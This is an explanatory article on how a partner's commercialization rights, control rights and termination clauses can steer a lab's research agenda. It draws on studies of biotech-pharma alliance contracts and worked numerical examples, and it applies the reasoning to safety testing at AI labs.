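# How a partner's commercialization rights can change a lab's research priorities: evidence from drug alliances and AI labs

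## What does it mean for a partner to hold commercialization rights over a lab's work?

Commercialization rights are contractual rights to use, sell or distribute the results of research. A lab (a biotechnology firm, a university laboratory, an AI developer) often grants them to a larger company, its partner, before it has any results, because research costs money for years before it earns any. The partner funds or supplies the work and may later sell the results. An alliance is an arrangement in which the two remain separate organizations but share research, money and rights under a contract.

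Most of what economists know about alliances comes from the drug industry. Lerner and Malmendier (2008), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, put the number of biotechnology alliances signed in 2005 at about 700, with some $56 billion in promised payments before any product went on sale. Alliances had overtaken share offerings in the 1990s as the main source of money for biotech firms. Many of the contracts are public, because US rules require listed companies to disclose contracts that matter to their business, and biotech firms tend to file the full text. AI developers have since signed deals with large technology companies that partly resemble these alliances. The concern in both industries is that a company with the right to sell a lab's results will steer the lab's research.

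### A drug alliance from signing to sale

A hypothetical lab of 20 scientists has found a protein involved in diabetes and has an idea for blocking it, but has no drug yet. It signs an alliance with a large drug company. The figures that follow are invented round numbers.

On signing, the partner makes an upfront payment of $20 million, which the lab keeps whatever happens. In return, the lab grants an exclusive licence, which lets the partner use or sell a result and bars the lab from giving anyone else that permission. The licence covers diabetes drugs that act on this one protein, anywhere in the world. The lab usually keeps its patents and only promises to license them. The partner also takes an option on a second protein, which is a right to take a licence later on terms set now. Here the partner can wait three years, look at the data, and then decide whether to pay another $10 million.

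The partner pays $5 million a year towards the research for four years, which covers salaries and materials without giving the lab a profit. A joint steering committee, with three members from each side, meets every few months to review the results and revise the research plan.

The milestone payments come next, and the partner owes each one only when a stated event occurs. The lab receives $5 million when the two sides settle on a candidate drug, $5 million at the start of the first trial in people, $15 million at the start of the last and largest trial, and $35 million when a regulator approves the drug. By then the lab has little left to do, because the partner took over once there was a candidate and has run and paid for the trials. On the day of approval the lab has received $100 million in all: $20 million at signing, $20 million for research and $60 million in milestone payments.

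After that, the lab's income comes from a revenue share, a percentage of sales that one side pays the other. In drug contracts, this is called a royalty. At a royalty of 8%, a drug with $500 million in annual sales earns the lab $40 million a year.

Most drug projects fail long before that point, so the contract also has to provide for ending the alliance. A termination right lets the partner do this, in some contracts without giving a reason. Suppose the partner ends the alliance after two years. The lab has received $30 million and spent $10 million of it on the research. It loses the $10 million of research funding still to come, along with any chance of the milestone payments and the royalty.

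When a partner drops a project, the lab's options depend on who holds the rights. If the contract returns them to the lab, the lab can continue alone or look for another partner. If it doesn't, the old partner may keep the rights without developing the project, which is known as shelving. A partner can also shelve a project without ending the alliance, by doing very little work on it. The usual protection is a diligence obligation, which is the rights holder's promise to make a stated effort to develop the project, such as starting a trial by a certain date. Labiotech, a biotechnology news site, lists the extent of this obligation and control over the research among the hardest non-financial terms to negotiate.

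A real alliance has the same structure, with larger sums. Septerna's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice US companies file to report major events, sets out the terms between Septerna, a Californian biotech firm, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs. Novo Nordisk agreed to pay $195 million upfront, all of Septerna's research costs on four programmes, about $500 million in milestone payments for each programme, and a mid-to-high single-digit percentage royalty. It gets exclusive licences to drugs that act on a specified list of receptors, the proteins through which cells pick up signals. Septerna works on each programme until there is a candidate drug, and Novo Nordisk then takes over.

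When they announced the deal, the companies valued it at about $2.2 billion. The upfront payment is less than a tenth of that, and nearly all the rest depends on events that may never happen. At the end of 2025, Septerna did not yet consider any of the milestone payments probable, according to *Collaboration and Research Service Agreements*, a note in its accounts for that year.

### Rights over results, shares in the company and seats on the board

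The invented contract does not make the partner an owner of the lab. A shareholder has a claim on the whole company, including its future projects, and can usually vote for its directors, while a licence holder has a claim only on specified results. The drug company could sell the diabetes drug for twenty years without owning any shares in the lab, and an investor who owned a third of the lab could still have no right to sell anything it makes.

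Some partners hold both a licence and shares in the lab, which makes it easy to mistake an effect of the shareholding for an effect of the licence. Lerner and Malmendier partly addressed this problem by excluding agreements in which the partner owned at least half of the lab or had an option to buy it. The same distinction applies in AI, where Microsoft lists its licence to OpenAI's models and products separately from its revenue share and its shareholding.

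A board seat gives a partner a different kind of influence from a seat on a joint steering committee. Directors vote on the whole company's budget, appoint its chief executive and owe their duties to the company. Committee members deal with the research plan of one alliance and answer to whichever side appointed them. A partner with three committee seats and no director can have a great deal of influence over a joint diabetes project but none over the rest of the lab's work.

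### How the rights could reach the research agenda

A partner's rights could plausibly affect a lab's choice of research in three ways. The partner may have a say in choosing projects, pay for particular results, or have the power to drop a project while keeping the rights to it.

A say in choosing projects gives the partner the most direct influence over the research. A contractual right to decide something about the research, such as which projects go ahead, is called a control right. Equal seats on a joint committee don't settle who holds that right. Suppose the lab's three members want another year to find out why the protein behaves oddly in liver cells, and the partner's three want to pick a candidate drug now. Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of deadlock in *Hybrid administrative interfaces*, which looks at biopharmaceutical alliances whose committees decide by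 consensus. Some contracts let one partner decide a disputed matter, and they argue that this is more likely where a stalemate would be costly. In this example, the liver study would stop if the contract gave the drug company the final decision.

Novo Nordisk has a control right of this sort. Within certain limits, it may modify Septerna's research plans and start additional programmes. Septerna's accounts allocate $41.2 million to this right, about a fifth of the $195 million upfront payment. That is an accounting estimate based on the discount Novo Nordisk would get on the extra work and the chance that it will ask for it, so it does not measure the price of control in general.

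Exclusivity can also limit a lab's choice of projects by closing off a field. In 1993 the biotech firm Alkermes sued Cortex Pharmaceuticals, its contracting partner, over Cortex's research on a drug for spasms of the brain's arteries. Alkermes claimed that this work violated its exclusive right to develop applications for neurological disorders. A lab that has given a partner exclusive rights to a field may have to forgo promising research there, even if no committee ever discusses it.

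Payments for particular results can change a lab's priorities without anyone giving orders. In the invented alliance, choosing a candidate drug brings in $5 million, as much as a full year of research funding, while explaining the odd behaviour in liver cells brings in nothing. This gives a manager who is short of cash a reason to put choosing a candidate first, and even to push a weak one forward. The contract alone can't establish whether managers do either.

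If a partner can drop a project and keep the rights, the lab may be unable to continue the work even if it finds the money. This gives the lab good reason to keep the partner happy, even if the partner never uses that power. Lerner and Malmendier studied 580 biotechnology contracts signed between 1980 and 2001. In about 39% of them the partner could end the alliance unconditionally, and in 11% it could do so and also obtain broad rights to the technology.

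The 39% includes clauses that let the partner leave over a "breach" by the lab. Lerner and Malmendier counted these as unconditional, reasoning that they work much like an open exit in practice. The 11% is probably too low for the industry as a whole, because the contracts came from public filings, which over-represent larger and better-financed labs.

They also offer an explanation for the harsher clause. Partners told them they worried that researchers would spend the money on other projects or on purely academic questions. The risk of losing its technology discourages a lab from doing so. If this explanation is right, the partner intends at least some of the clause's influence on the lab's research.

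### Safety research and basic research

Two kinds of work seem especially exposed to commercial pressure. One is basic research, which aims at understanding, with no product specified in advance. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which statistical offices use to classify research spending, similarly defines it as work "without any particular application or use in view". The manual separates pure basic research, done only to advance knowledge, from "oriented" basic research, which people fund because they expect it to help with a broad problem later, such as saving energy. Both count as basic research here, though companies will mostly do the oriented kind. According to the manual, researchers usually publish the results of basic research and don't generally sell them. An exclusive right to sell those results is therefore worth little to a partner.

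Safety research is work to find, measure or prevent harm from AI systems, whether or not it also improves a product. If researchers train a chatbot to stop inventing medical advice, they make it both less dangerous and easier to sell, so a partner with the right to sell it should welcome the work. But if they spend six weeks before a release testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the partner has to pay for the tests and wait longer for the launch, and customers will not notice any difference in the product.

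A partner's rights could therefore push the two sorts of safety work in opposite directions. A lab might double its total spending on safety while cutting back on every test that delays a product, and anyone looking only at the total would see an improvement. A test can also move from one sort to the other. One that only adds expense today becomes a selling point if large customers start asking for it, and a condition of sale if a government requires it.

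Some work is both safety research and basic research. For example, studying how a neural network represents concepts internally may one day help detect dangerous behaviour, even if the researchers have no product in mind when they start.

### Telling the effect of the rights from the effect of needing money

Suppose that in its third year the invented lab closes its study of liver cells and moves the scientists to the candidate drug. The partner's rights may have caused this. But a lab that is running out of money will drop work that doesn't pay, whoever funds it, and shareholders can be as impatient as any drug company. The test is whether the lab would have chosen differently if it had the same need for money but the partner had no commercialization rights.

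The right comparison is with an otherwise identical lab that raised the same amount from investors who took shares but no licence. The rights made the difference if that lab keeps its liver study going, but if it closes the study too, the need for money explains the decision. A comparison with a lab that has unlimited funds would blame the partner for an ordinary shortage of money, while a comparison with a lab that has no funds would credit the partner's rights with research that its cash paid for. When Septerna's chief executive said that the Novo Nordisk deal would give the firm resources for its other programmes, he was describing an effect of the cash. Comparing the labs also doesn't show whether a change was for the worse, because scientists can be wrong about which project deserves another year.

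No lab has an identical counterpart to compare it with, so the evidence has to come from approximations: similar labs with different contracts, the same lab before and after its contract changed, or records of who proposed a decision and who objected. It helps to look at the whole lab as well as the project in the contract. The typical lab in Lerner and Malmendier's sample had signed four other alliances in the previous three years, most of them in overlapping technologies, so pressure from one partner may lead a lab to neglect its other work.

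Partners also choose which labs to work with, so a lab's priorities may match its partner's without the partner having influenced them. Septerna was already working on metabolic disease when it signed with Novo Nordisk, and the alliance included Septerna's most advanced programme in that field. If a survey found that Novo Nordisk's partners tend to study obesity and diabetes, that would not show that Novo Nordisk had changed their research priorities.

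## Why would a partner's right to sell the results change what a lab studies?

A partner's share of sales, taken alone, should push a lab away from product work. If the lab must hand over half of what a product earns, it gains less from working on products, while research the partner has no claim on is worth as much to the lab as before. So if partners do pull labs towards products, some other term in the contract must be responsible.

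### Dividing 100 units of effort

Suppose a lab has 100 units of effort to divide between product work, p, and exploratory work, e. Product work earns 10√p and exploratory work earns 10√e, so each extra unit of either earns less than the one before. The first 25 units of product work earn 50, and the next 25 earn only about 21. Exploratory work might pay off through later discoveries, or through a scientific reputation that attracts staff and grants. A lab that keeps everything it earns does best by splitting its effort 50/50.

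Now a partner takes half of the product income. The lab's income becomes 5√p + 10√e, which is highest when e is four times p, so the lab moves to 20 units of product work and 80 of exploratory work. It shifts its effort because the partner has a claim on only one kind of result. An investor who took half of all the lab's income would halve the reward for both kinds of work, and 50/50 would remain the best split.

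Suppose the contract also lets the partner withdraw its funding if p is below 70. The lab earns 111.8 at 20/80 and 96.6 at 70/30, so raising p to 70 costs it about 15. It will do so if the funding is worth more than that.

| Arrangement | Product / exploratory effort | Lab's income | Partner's or investor's income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps everything | 50 / 50 | 141.4 | 0 | 141.4 |
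| Investor takes half of all income | 50 / 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| Partner takes half of product income | 20 / 80 | 111.8 | 22.4 | 134.2 |
| Same share, and funding depends on p ≥ 70 | 70 / 30 | 96.6 | 41.8 | 138.4 |

(The incomes leave out the funding itself.)

The threat raises the lab's product work to 70 units, well above the 50 it would have chosen with no partner. Total income still rises, from 134 to 138, because the revenue share had led the lab to explore more than was best for the two combined. But the partner has no reason to stop at 70. If the lab stood to lose 30 units of funding, it would accept a demand for 87 units of product work, and total income would fall to 129, below its level before the threat.

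### Measured and unmeasured work

The example assumes that the partner can see how the lab spends its effort. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when one party pays another to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and a teacher has limited attention. Paying for scores makes teachers work harder on what the tests cover, partly at the expense of everything else.

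For the case of one measured and one unmeasured task, they derived the best reward per unit of measured work. In simplified notation it is

reward = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + risk term).

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The number k is how many units of unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. The risk term grows with the noise in the measurement and with the employee's dislike of an uncertain income. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and risk is ignored, the best reward is 4 when each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. When it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −2, and the employer does best to pay nothing extra for measured work, even if it can measure that work perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as one reason why so many employees receive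 a fixed wage.

Unlike this employer, a partner with rights to one product gets nothing from exploratory work outside its licence, so its B₂ is close to zero. It has no reason to limit the reward for product work, no matter how much other research that reward displaces. An owner of the whole lab would have to take that loss into account. A partner with options on the lab's later discoveries falls somewhere in between. Multitask theory therefore gives a reason to expect more distortion from a narrow right to sell than from ownership of the lab, at least where the two kinds of research compete for the same people.

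Exploratory work and product work don't always compete. If exploration makes product work easier, k is negative, and paying for products also encourages exploration. A lab that needs to understand a protein's odd behaviour before it can choose a drug may study the protein more carefully because the drug pays. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from sales forces and fast-food restaurants.

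In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can also make a task more attractive by forbidding the alternatives instead of raising the reward. They show that it should restrict outside activities most when it can't easily measure the work it is paying for. A firm can leave a salesperson on commission fairly free during working hours because the commission already directs their attention to selling, but a fixed wage gives an official no similar incentive. Research resembles the official's work more than the salesperson's, which may be why partners ask for control rights and exclusivity when they could promise a larger payment for success.

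### Why a lab short of money gives up ownership

A lab that knows all this could refuse to give up its rights, or ask a high price for them. *The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) examines who ends up owning an innovation that nobody can describe in a contract beforehand. It considers a research unit, which makes the discovery, and a customer, which can use it. Both can contribute to the project to make success more likely, and they bargain over the proceeds afterwards. Ownership determines how much each side can expect from that bargaining, and so how much each is willing to contribute.

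In another example with invented numbers, an innovation is worth 100. If the lab owns it, the two sides bargain and get 50 each, but if the partner owns it, the partner can use it without paying the lab anything more. The lab works harder when it has something to gain, so the chance of success is 60% if the lab owns the innovation and 40% if the partner does. The expected total, before subtracting the cost of either side's effort, is 60 under the lab's ownership and 40 under the partner's.

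But the partner expects only 30 if the lab owns the innovation, compared with 40 if the partner owns it. The partner would therefore give up ownership for a little over 10, which the lab would gladly pay, since ownership is worth 30 to it. If the lab has no cash, the partner keeps the rights, and the innovation is less likely than it would be if the lab owned it. Partner ownership would be better if the partner's contribution mattered more, as it might once a drug has reached large trials.

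This result depends on the lab being short of money, and there is some evidence that money matters in this way. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, found that biotech firms with more money kept more of the control rights. Kusterer and Schmitz (2017), in *The Management of Innovation: Experimental Evidence*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 576 people, some playing the research unit and others the customer. Ownership affected both the investments and the division of the revenue, much as Aghion and Tirole had predicted. But when the players could talk to each other, the customer's reluctance to give up ownership to a partner without cash was less of a problem. Companies negotiating an alliance talk for months, so the basic model may exaggerate how much value they lose.

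Aghion and Tirole's argument is about how much effort goes into an innovation, but it extends easily to which innovation a lab works on. A lab that has signed away the rights to its product and has other ideas of its own will be tempted to work on those instead, as in the move to 20/80 above. The partner can foresee this and will want a contract term to prevent it.

### Ending the alliance and keeping the research

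A rule such as p ≥ 70 is of little use unless a court can tell product work from exploratory work, which it usually can't in early research. Lerner and Malmendier argue that a partner most needs the right to leave at will with the technology when a court can't tell the two apart.

A lab can have several reasons to divert the partner's money. It may have another alliance on better terms, or a drug of its own that would impress the stock market and whose profits it would keep entirely. Many labs have also signed alliances with several companies over a single compound, each for a different disease, which makes it hard to tell where one project ends and the next begins. Researchers may also want to run more experiments for a leading journal when the results would already justify an application to the regulator, since former professors run many of these firms and some of the younger staff hope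 to return to universities. Around 1980, the Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy worried about both the outside projects and the academic publications of its partner ALZA.

An early draft of Lerner and Malmendier's *Contractibility and Contract Design in Strategic Alliances* (2003) also describes a tendency to end failing projects too late. Founders can be so attached to their original discovery that people in the industry call it "founder syndrome". A partner that ends such a project changes what the lab studies, and that decision may be right.

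Lerner and Malmendier checked whether labs are more academic than their partners. They picked 100 contracts at random and, for each, compared one patent application from each side, filed around the time of signing. The labs' patents cited an average of 26.9 non-patent sources, mostly journal articles, compared with 13.7 for the partners' patents. The two sides cited other patents about equally often, so the labs weren't just citing more of everything. This shows that the two sides' interests differed, but not that any lab diverted money.

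The figures here are invented to illustrate their algebraic model. The partner invests 30, and the lab then chooses between narrow research, aimed at the agreed product, and broad research, which builds the lab's reputation and may lead to unrelated discoveries. Narrow research produces a product worth 100 and side benefits worth 10, while broad research produces a product worth 40 and side benefits worth 50. The partner has the rights to the product, and the lab keeps the side benefits. The partner can see which research the lab has done but couldn't prove it in court. Under an ordinary contract, the lab chooses broad research and gets 50, and the partner makes 10 after recovering its investment.

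Now the contract lets the partner terminate the alliance and take the rights to everything the lab has found. A partner that leaves gets only half the product's value, because it loses the lab's help, and a tenth of the side benefits. If it stays, it must pay the lab 15. After broad research, staying brings the partner 40 − 15 = 25 and leaving brings 20 + 5 = 25. The model assumes that the partner leaves when the two are equal, so the lab gets nothing. After narrow research, staying brings the partner 85 and leaving brings 51, so it stays and the lab gets 25. The lab therefore chooses narrow research, and the partner makes 55 instead of 10 without using its right to terminate.

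The payments have to fall within certain limits. Let α be the fraction of the product's value that the partner can realise alone, and ε the fraction of the side benefits. The clause works if

(1 − α) × 40 − ε × 50 ≤ payment for staying − payment for leaving < (1 − α) × 100 − ε × 10.

If α is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the difference must be at least 15 and less than 49. Below 15, the partner would stay even after broad research, so its threat to leave would not be credible. At 49 or above, it would leave even after narrow research, so the lab would have no reason to do what the partner wants.

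In this case the partner isn't tempted to abuse its right, because it needs the lab. A partner that could realise almost all of the product's value alone would be tempted, because by leaving after narrow research it would lose almost nothing and gain side discoveries worth 1. The contract must then require a termination payment to the lab of more than 1. The payment can't exceed 5, or the partner would also stay after broad research.

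In the model, the partner can impose the less valuable research. If the side benefits of broad research rise from 50 to 80, broad research is worth 120 in total, against 110 for narrow research. The partner still makes 58 by using the clause to impose narrow research and only 10 if it lets the lab choose. The lab could pay the partner to accept broad research, but only if it had the money. As with Aghion and Tirole's innovation, the lab's lack of money can lead to a worse result for the two sides together.

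The threat also depends on the partner being willing to carry it out. Suppose that, in the original example, the lab does broad research anyway and then offers to continue without the payment of 15. The partner would get 40 by accepting and 25 by leaving, so it would accept, and the lab would get 50 instead of 25. Lerner and Malmendier acknowledge this problem and show in an appendix that the clause is still worthwhile when the two sides can renegotiate, but in fewer cases. A real partner with a reputation for leaving might have less trouble with this.

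### Evidence from 580 contracts

If this explanation is right, partners should ask for the clause when they can't specify the research in advance. Lerner and Malmendier sorted contracts by whether they specified a lead product, the particular compound an alliance is meant to develop. In a 2001 contract, Isis Pharmaceuticals and Eli Lilly identified the compound by name and patent number. Cubist and Novartis, by contrast, agreed in 1999 only to look for a few promising targets for new antibiotics. About 37% of the contracts specified no lead product, and another 11% were unclear.

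Partners had both an unconditional right to terminate and broad rights to the technology in 15% of the contracts with no lead product, compared with 9% of the others. After adjusting for the date, the lab's finances, its patents and several other characteristics, Lerner and Malmendier estimated that lacking a lead product raised the odds of these terms by 97%. The result was almost the same when they compared contracts signed by the same large drug company, so the pattern doesn't come only from companies that demand harsh terms choosing early research.

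The combination of terms matters. Contracts with no lead product were no more likely to include an unconditional right to leave, when that right was counted separately from rights to the technology. They were also no more likely to combine broad rights to the technology with a right to leave after a specified event, such as bankruptcy. If partners had simply wanted a way out of uncertain projects, the right to leave should have been enough.

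The association was also clearer among labs with lower net income, as the theory predicts, but the difference between poorer and richer labs could be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that labs with no definite product to offer have less bargaining power and must accept worse terms. Lerner and Malmendier doubt this because the association was strongest among labs that had gone public with prestigious investment banks, which presumably had more bargaining power. They concede that they can't observe bargaining power directly.

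Even on this reading, 85% of the contracts with no lead product lacked the clause, so most partners dealt with the problem in some other way or put up with it. The study is good evidence that some partners contract for a way to keep labs on the agreed project, but it has no data on what the labs went on to study, so it can't show whether the clause works.

If it does work, partners are applying it where it could harm science most. *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*, a theoretical paper, describes the choice between university and company research as a choice between creative control and focus. It concludes that scientists' freedom to follow their own interests can be indispensable at an early stage. The economist Gustavo Manso has similarly argued that contracts meant to encourage exploration should tolerate early failure. Lerner and Malmendier found the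 harshest terms most often in alliances with no lead product, which are usually at this early stage.

### When a partner would want more safety research

So far the partner has cared only about income from a product. If it also has to pay when the product causes harm, it has a reason to want more testing, possibly more than the lab wants.

Suppose an AI lab's partner sells the lab's model to banks, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would cost 100 in compensation. A test that costs 6 would find the fault in time. The expected loss is 10, so a company that would have to pay the full compensation should be willing to buy the test. But if the lab is liable and has only 30, it can lose at most 30, so its expected loss is 3 and on financial grounds alone it would skip the test. A large partner that had taken on the liability could lose the full 100, and would insist on testing. The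 partner's rights would then push the lab towards safety research, because the partner has more to lose than the lab.

The prediction depends on who is harmed and how much the partner would lose. If the harm falls on strangers whom no court would compensate, neither company saves anything by preventing it. If the partner's contracts with the banks limit its liability to 40, its expected loss falls to 4 and it too would skip the test. The risk of losing customers after a failure can have the same effect as legal liability, because the partner will count that loss as well.

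A partner must also be able to tell whether a product is reliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that contracts for commercial buildings often include penalties for late completion, while contracts for remodelling a home seldom do. They suggest that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so these buyers can press for speed without getting a worse building. By the same reasoning, a partner that can test how often a model gives wrong answers can demand both an early release and a low error rate. But it can't check for a failure too rare to show up in ordinary tests, so pressure for an early release may reduce the lab's work on that failure.

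Taking liability away from the lab can also weaken its reason to prevent accidents. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that homeowners with fire insurance have too little reason to spend money on preventing fires, and a lab whose partner pays for every accident has much the same problem. The partner would then have to require the safety research by contract and check that the lab had done it. The control rights needed for this could also be used to cut exploratory work.

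## Which side controls the research in a drug alliance?

In most drug alliances economists have examined, the partner could stop the research but did not formally run it. Lerner and Merges analysed 200 contracts that biotech firms signed with drug companies or other biotech firms between 1980 and 1995, and recorded which of 25 control rights each contract gave the partner. Nearly all the contracts let the partner shelve projects, but only 12 gave it control of the alliance's top governing body.

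### Counting 25 rights

Lerner and Merges kept only the rights that appeared in between 5% and 95% of the contracts, since a right that every partner holds can't be used to distinguish one contract from another. They counted each right equally, whether it let the partner stop a project or buy the lab's shares on the open market.

| Right held by the partner | Approximate share of the 200 contracts |
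|---|---|
| Shelve projects | 93% |
| Market the product alone | 81% |
| Own at least part of the patents | 72% |
| Manage the clinical trials | 57% |
| Delay the lab's publications | 35% |
| End the alliance without giving a cause | 32% |
| Sit on the lab's board | 21% |
| End particular projects | 12% |
| Control the alliance's top governing body | 6% |

(These totals follow from the overlaps between rights that Lerner and Merges published, such as how many contracts with one right also contained another. They could be off by a percentage point or two.)

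The same arithmetic gives the average partner about nine of the 25 rights, fewer than some later accounts suggest. *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, a chapter in the 2022 book *The Business of Biotechnology*, says that the drug company normally keeps the vast majority of control rights. The partner's nine do tend to include the rights that decide whether a drug reaches patients. A right that the partner lacks doesn't necessarily belong to the lab, because the two sides may share it or the contract may not mention it.

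Most of the common rights apply once there is a drug to test and sell. Fewer contracts gave the partner direct authority over earlier work, though a partner that can shelve a project has influence at any stage. The right to delay publications matters most for basic research.

A contract can also give each side less control in practice than its terms suggest. Robinson and Stuart (2002), in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, examined 126 contracts for early research on genes and disease. Many required the lab to spend a set number of working hours on particular activities, and many required the drug company to develop the alliance's drugs as vigorously as its own. People in the industry told Robinson and Stuart that they knew of no explicit way to check either promise.

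### What poorer labs gave up

Partners held fewer rights over labs with more money. Each extra $100 million in a lab's shareholders' equity (its assets minus its debts) was associated with about 1.1 fewer rights for the partner. The association remained when Lerner and Merges controlled for the year of signing, earlier contracts between the same two companies, and rights that often appear together.

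However, the effect is small for a typical lab. Repligen, which signed an alliance with Eli Lilly in 1992, had total assets of $41 million, well above the sample average. A $41 million difference in total assets corresponds to about a third of one right. Even with patents, stock market conditions and several other factors included, the calculations explained no more than about a tenth of the variation between contracts. Most of what determines who gets control is therefore either outside these factors or missed by a simple count of rights. For instance, a lab might have willingly given up a right in return for a higher royalty.

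Net income had no clear relationship with control. Lerner and Merges think this is because a young lab with plenty of cash tends to spend it on research and so reports a larger loss. If they are right, Lerner and Malmendier's later comparison of labs by net income is a weak test of whether a shortage of cash matters.

Among richer labs, those with more patents on the technology got more rights, as you'd expect if patents give a lab bargaining power. Among poorer labs, though, more patents went with more rights for the partner. Lerner and Merges say this raises doubts about whether the companies design alliances to create the most value for both sides together. Perhaps partners take control when the technology is worth controlling and the lab needs money too badly to refuse.

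### ALZA and ImmuLogic

ALZA, which developed new ways of delivering drugs into the body, is the extreme case of a lab that couldn't refuse. When it signed with Ciba-Geigy in January 1978, it was spending $2 million a month more than it took in and had little more than $1 million in the bank, enough for about two weeks. It had also nearly exhausted its bank credit and broken several conditions of its loans. It couldn't raise money by selling shares, partly because investors thought its earlier statements had been too optimistic.

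Ciba-Geigy obtained 80% of ALZA's shareholder votes, eight of the eleven seats on its board, and a dominant vote on the joint committee that approved research projects. It could also block any alliance between ALZA and another company, and it could license and manufacture all of ALZA's current and future products. The case therefore can't show the effect of commercialization rights alone, because Ciba-Geigy also had much of an owner's power.

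Even with this much authority, Ciba-Geigy did not firmly control the research. ALZA's scientists bypassed Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and the two companies often had disputes. In November 1981, Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back to ALZA.

In March 1991 ImmuLogic, a developer of allergy drugs, was choosing between an alliance and a public share offering. Its managers feared that a drug company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic had almost run out of money, and then demand concessions. So they sold shares first, in May, and announced an alliance with the drug company Marion Merrell Dow in December. ImmuLogic kept many control rights, including an equal role in planning the US marketing strategy. The trade magazine *In Vivo* praised the deal as a partnership "in fact as well as name".

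Lerner and Merges plausibly attribute much of the difference between the two contracts to money, but the labs differed in other ways too. ALZA's managers had shown little ability to direct its research during the 1970s, so Ciba-Geigy would have had reason to want control even if ALZA had been rich. Investors may have bought ImmuLogic's shares because its science looked promising, and promising science would have helped ImmuLogic in any negotiation.

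### Bargaining power without money

A study of German alliances found no link between a lab's finances and its control rights. Häussler (2006), in *Can't Buy Me Rights!*, surveyed biotech firms about their most important alliance with a drug company and obtained details of 30 contracts. Of the 15 rights she asked about, the average lab held 3.6, counting a shared right as half. Labs that had raised more than €1 million held no more rights than labs that had raised less than €500,000, once she allowed for other differences.

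Labs held about three more of the 15 rights when the drug company had made the first approach, a much larger difference than any that Lerner and Merges linked to money. They also held about one more right for every three additional employees they had on the project. Häussler takes the number of employees as a sign of how much the project depends on the lab's effort, and Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts that the more it does, the more control the lab will have. But a lab may also assign more people to a project because it has more control over it.

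With only 30 contracts and three broad bands of funding, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the American one. Most of the labs were clients of a government-owned bank that helped finance young technology companies, so probably few were as desperate as ALZA. Still, the result on which side approached the other first suggests that cash is only one source of bargaining power. A lab with little money may be able to keep control of its work if a drug company has sought out its technology.

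Partners don't always want the harshest terms they can get. Two managers at large drug companies told Häussler that, not long before, they had earned a bonus for every deal they closed on attractive terms. After many joint projects failed and left partners unhappy, negotiators spent longer looking for terms that would keep both sides motivated. Managers may describe their own conduct too favorably in interviews, but a change of this kind could explain why evidence from the 1980s doesn't fit later alliances.

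### Which rights labs want to keep

Labs don't value all these rights equally, so counting the rights they gave up can exaggerate their loss. *Explaining Preferences for Control Rights in Strategic Alliances* (Haeussler and Higgins, 2012) analyzes 2009 survey answers from 157 biotech firms in North America and Europe that had already signed at least one alliance with a drug company. Managers rated the importance of eight rights from 1 to 5.

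In the survey of chief executives and heads of business development, ownership of patents came first, with an average score of 3.9, followed by the return of rights to the lab when an alliance ends, with 3.6. Managing clinical trials scored 2.9, and the right to publish came last, with 2.7. Scientists might have answered differently. But if managers rank publication last, a partner may not have to push very hard to restrict it.

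About 61% of the surveyed firms called the return of rights very or extremely important. This right appeared in 18% of a separate set of 165 contracts that Higgins had analysed earlier. The surveyed firms did not sign those contracts, and it is unclear from the comparison which side held the right, so this is only a rough sign that labs often fail to get what they want.

Drug companies want some of the same rights. Haeussler and Higgins note that their lawyers like to control patent strategy and lawsuits, in order to protect the money that the company will spend later on trials and marketing. In Häussler's German interviews, dealmakers named five rights as the most contested:

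- owning the patents that come out of the alliance
- controlling production
- developing the technology further after the alliance ends
- managing the alliance
- marketing the product worldwide

Labs in the German contracts gave up most of the marketing rights but kept much of the control over research. When a contract covered further development after the alliance, the lab's share of that right averaged 58%. Its share of the right to manage the alliance averaged 44%, and its share of worldwide marketing rights averaged 15%.

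Labs short of cash probably give up more rights because they have to. One could object to Lerner and Merges that these labs care less about the rights, but the survey suggests otherwise. Almost 80% of the firms surveyed said money was a very important reason for seeking an alliance, and those firms wanted much the same rights as the others.

### Early and late projects

The evidence on whether partners take more control of early projects is ambiguous. Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests that labs should keep more control early on, when success depends mostly on their effort. In the American contracts, however, a simple correlation shows partners holding slightly more rights in earlier-stage projects. This may partly reflect labs' lack of money, since early projects often belong to poor labs, and Lerner and Merges describe the overall evidence on project stage as more ambiguous than their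 result on money. In Germany, labs with early projects kept about half a right more of the five most contested rights, but this difference could fairly easily be due to chance.

Counting each side's rights may be the wrong way to tell which one controls the research. Haeussler and Higgins found that early-stage firms cared less than other firms about managing trials, manufacturing and marketing, but found no clear difference for patents or the return of rights. A lab that has never run a clinical trial may be happy to let the partner run one, which adds to the partner's count of rights without giving it more say over the laboratory work.

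### Alliances signed when money was scarce

Labs depend most on partners when investors won't buy their shares. In 1998, biotech firms raised $6.2 billion through alliances with drug companies, three times as much as they raised from public and private share sales combined, according to Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough's *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality*. Investor funding rises and falls across the whole industry, for reasons that have little to do with any one lab's science. Comparing periods of plentiful and scarce funding is therefore a better test of the effect of money than comparing rich and poor labs.

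Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, applied this test to 200 biotech alliances from 1980 to 1995. Alliances signed when investor funding was scarce were more likely to give the partner most of the control. They were also significantly less successful than other alliances, and disproportionately likely to be renegotiated if the market later improved. *The Business of Biotechnology* describes the difference in success as a lower chance of producing an FDA-approved drug.

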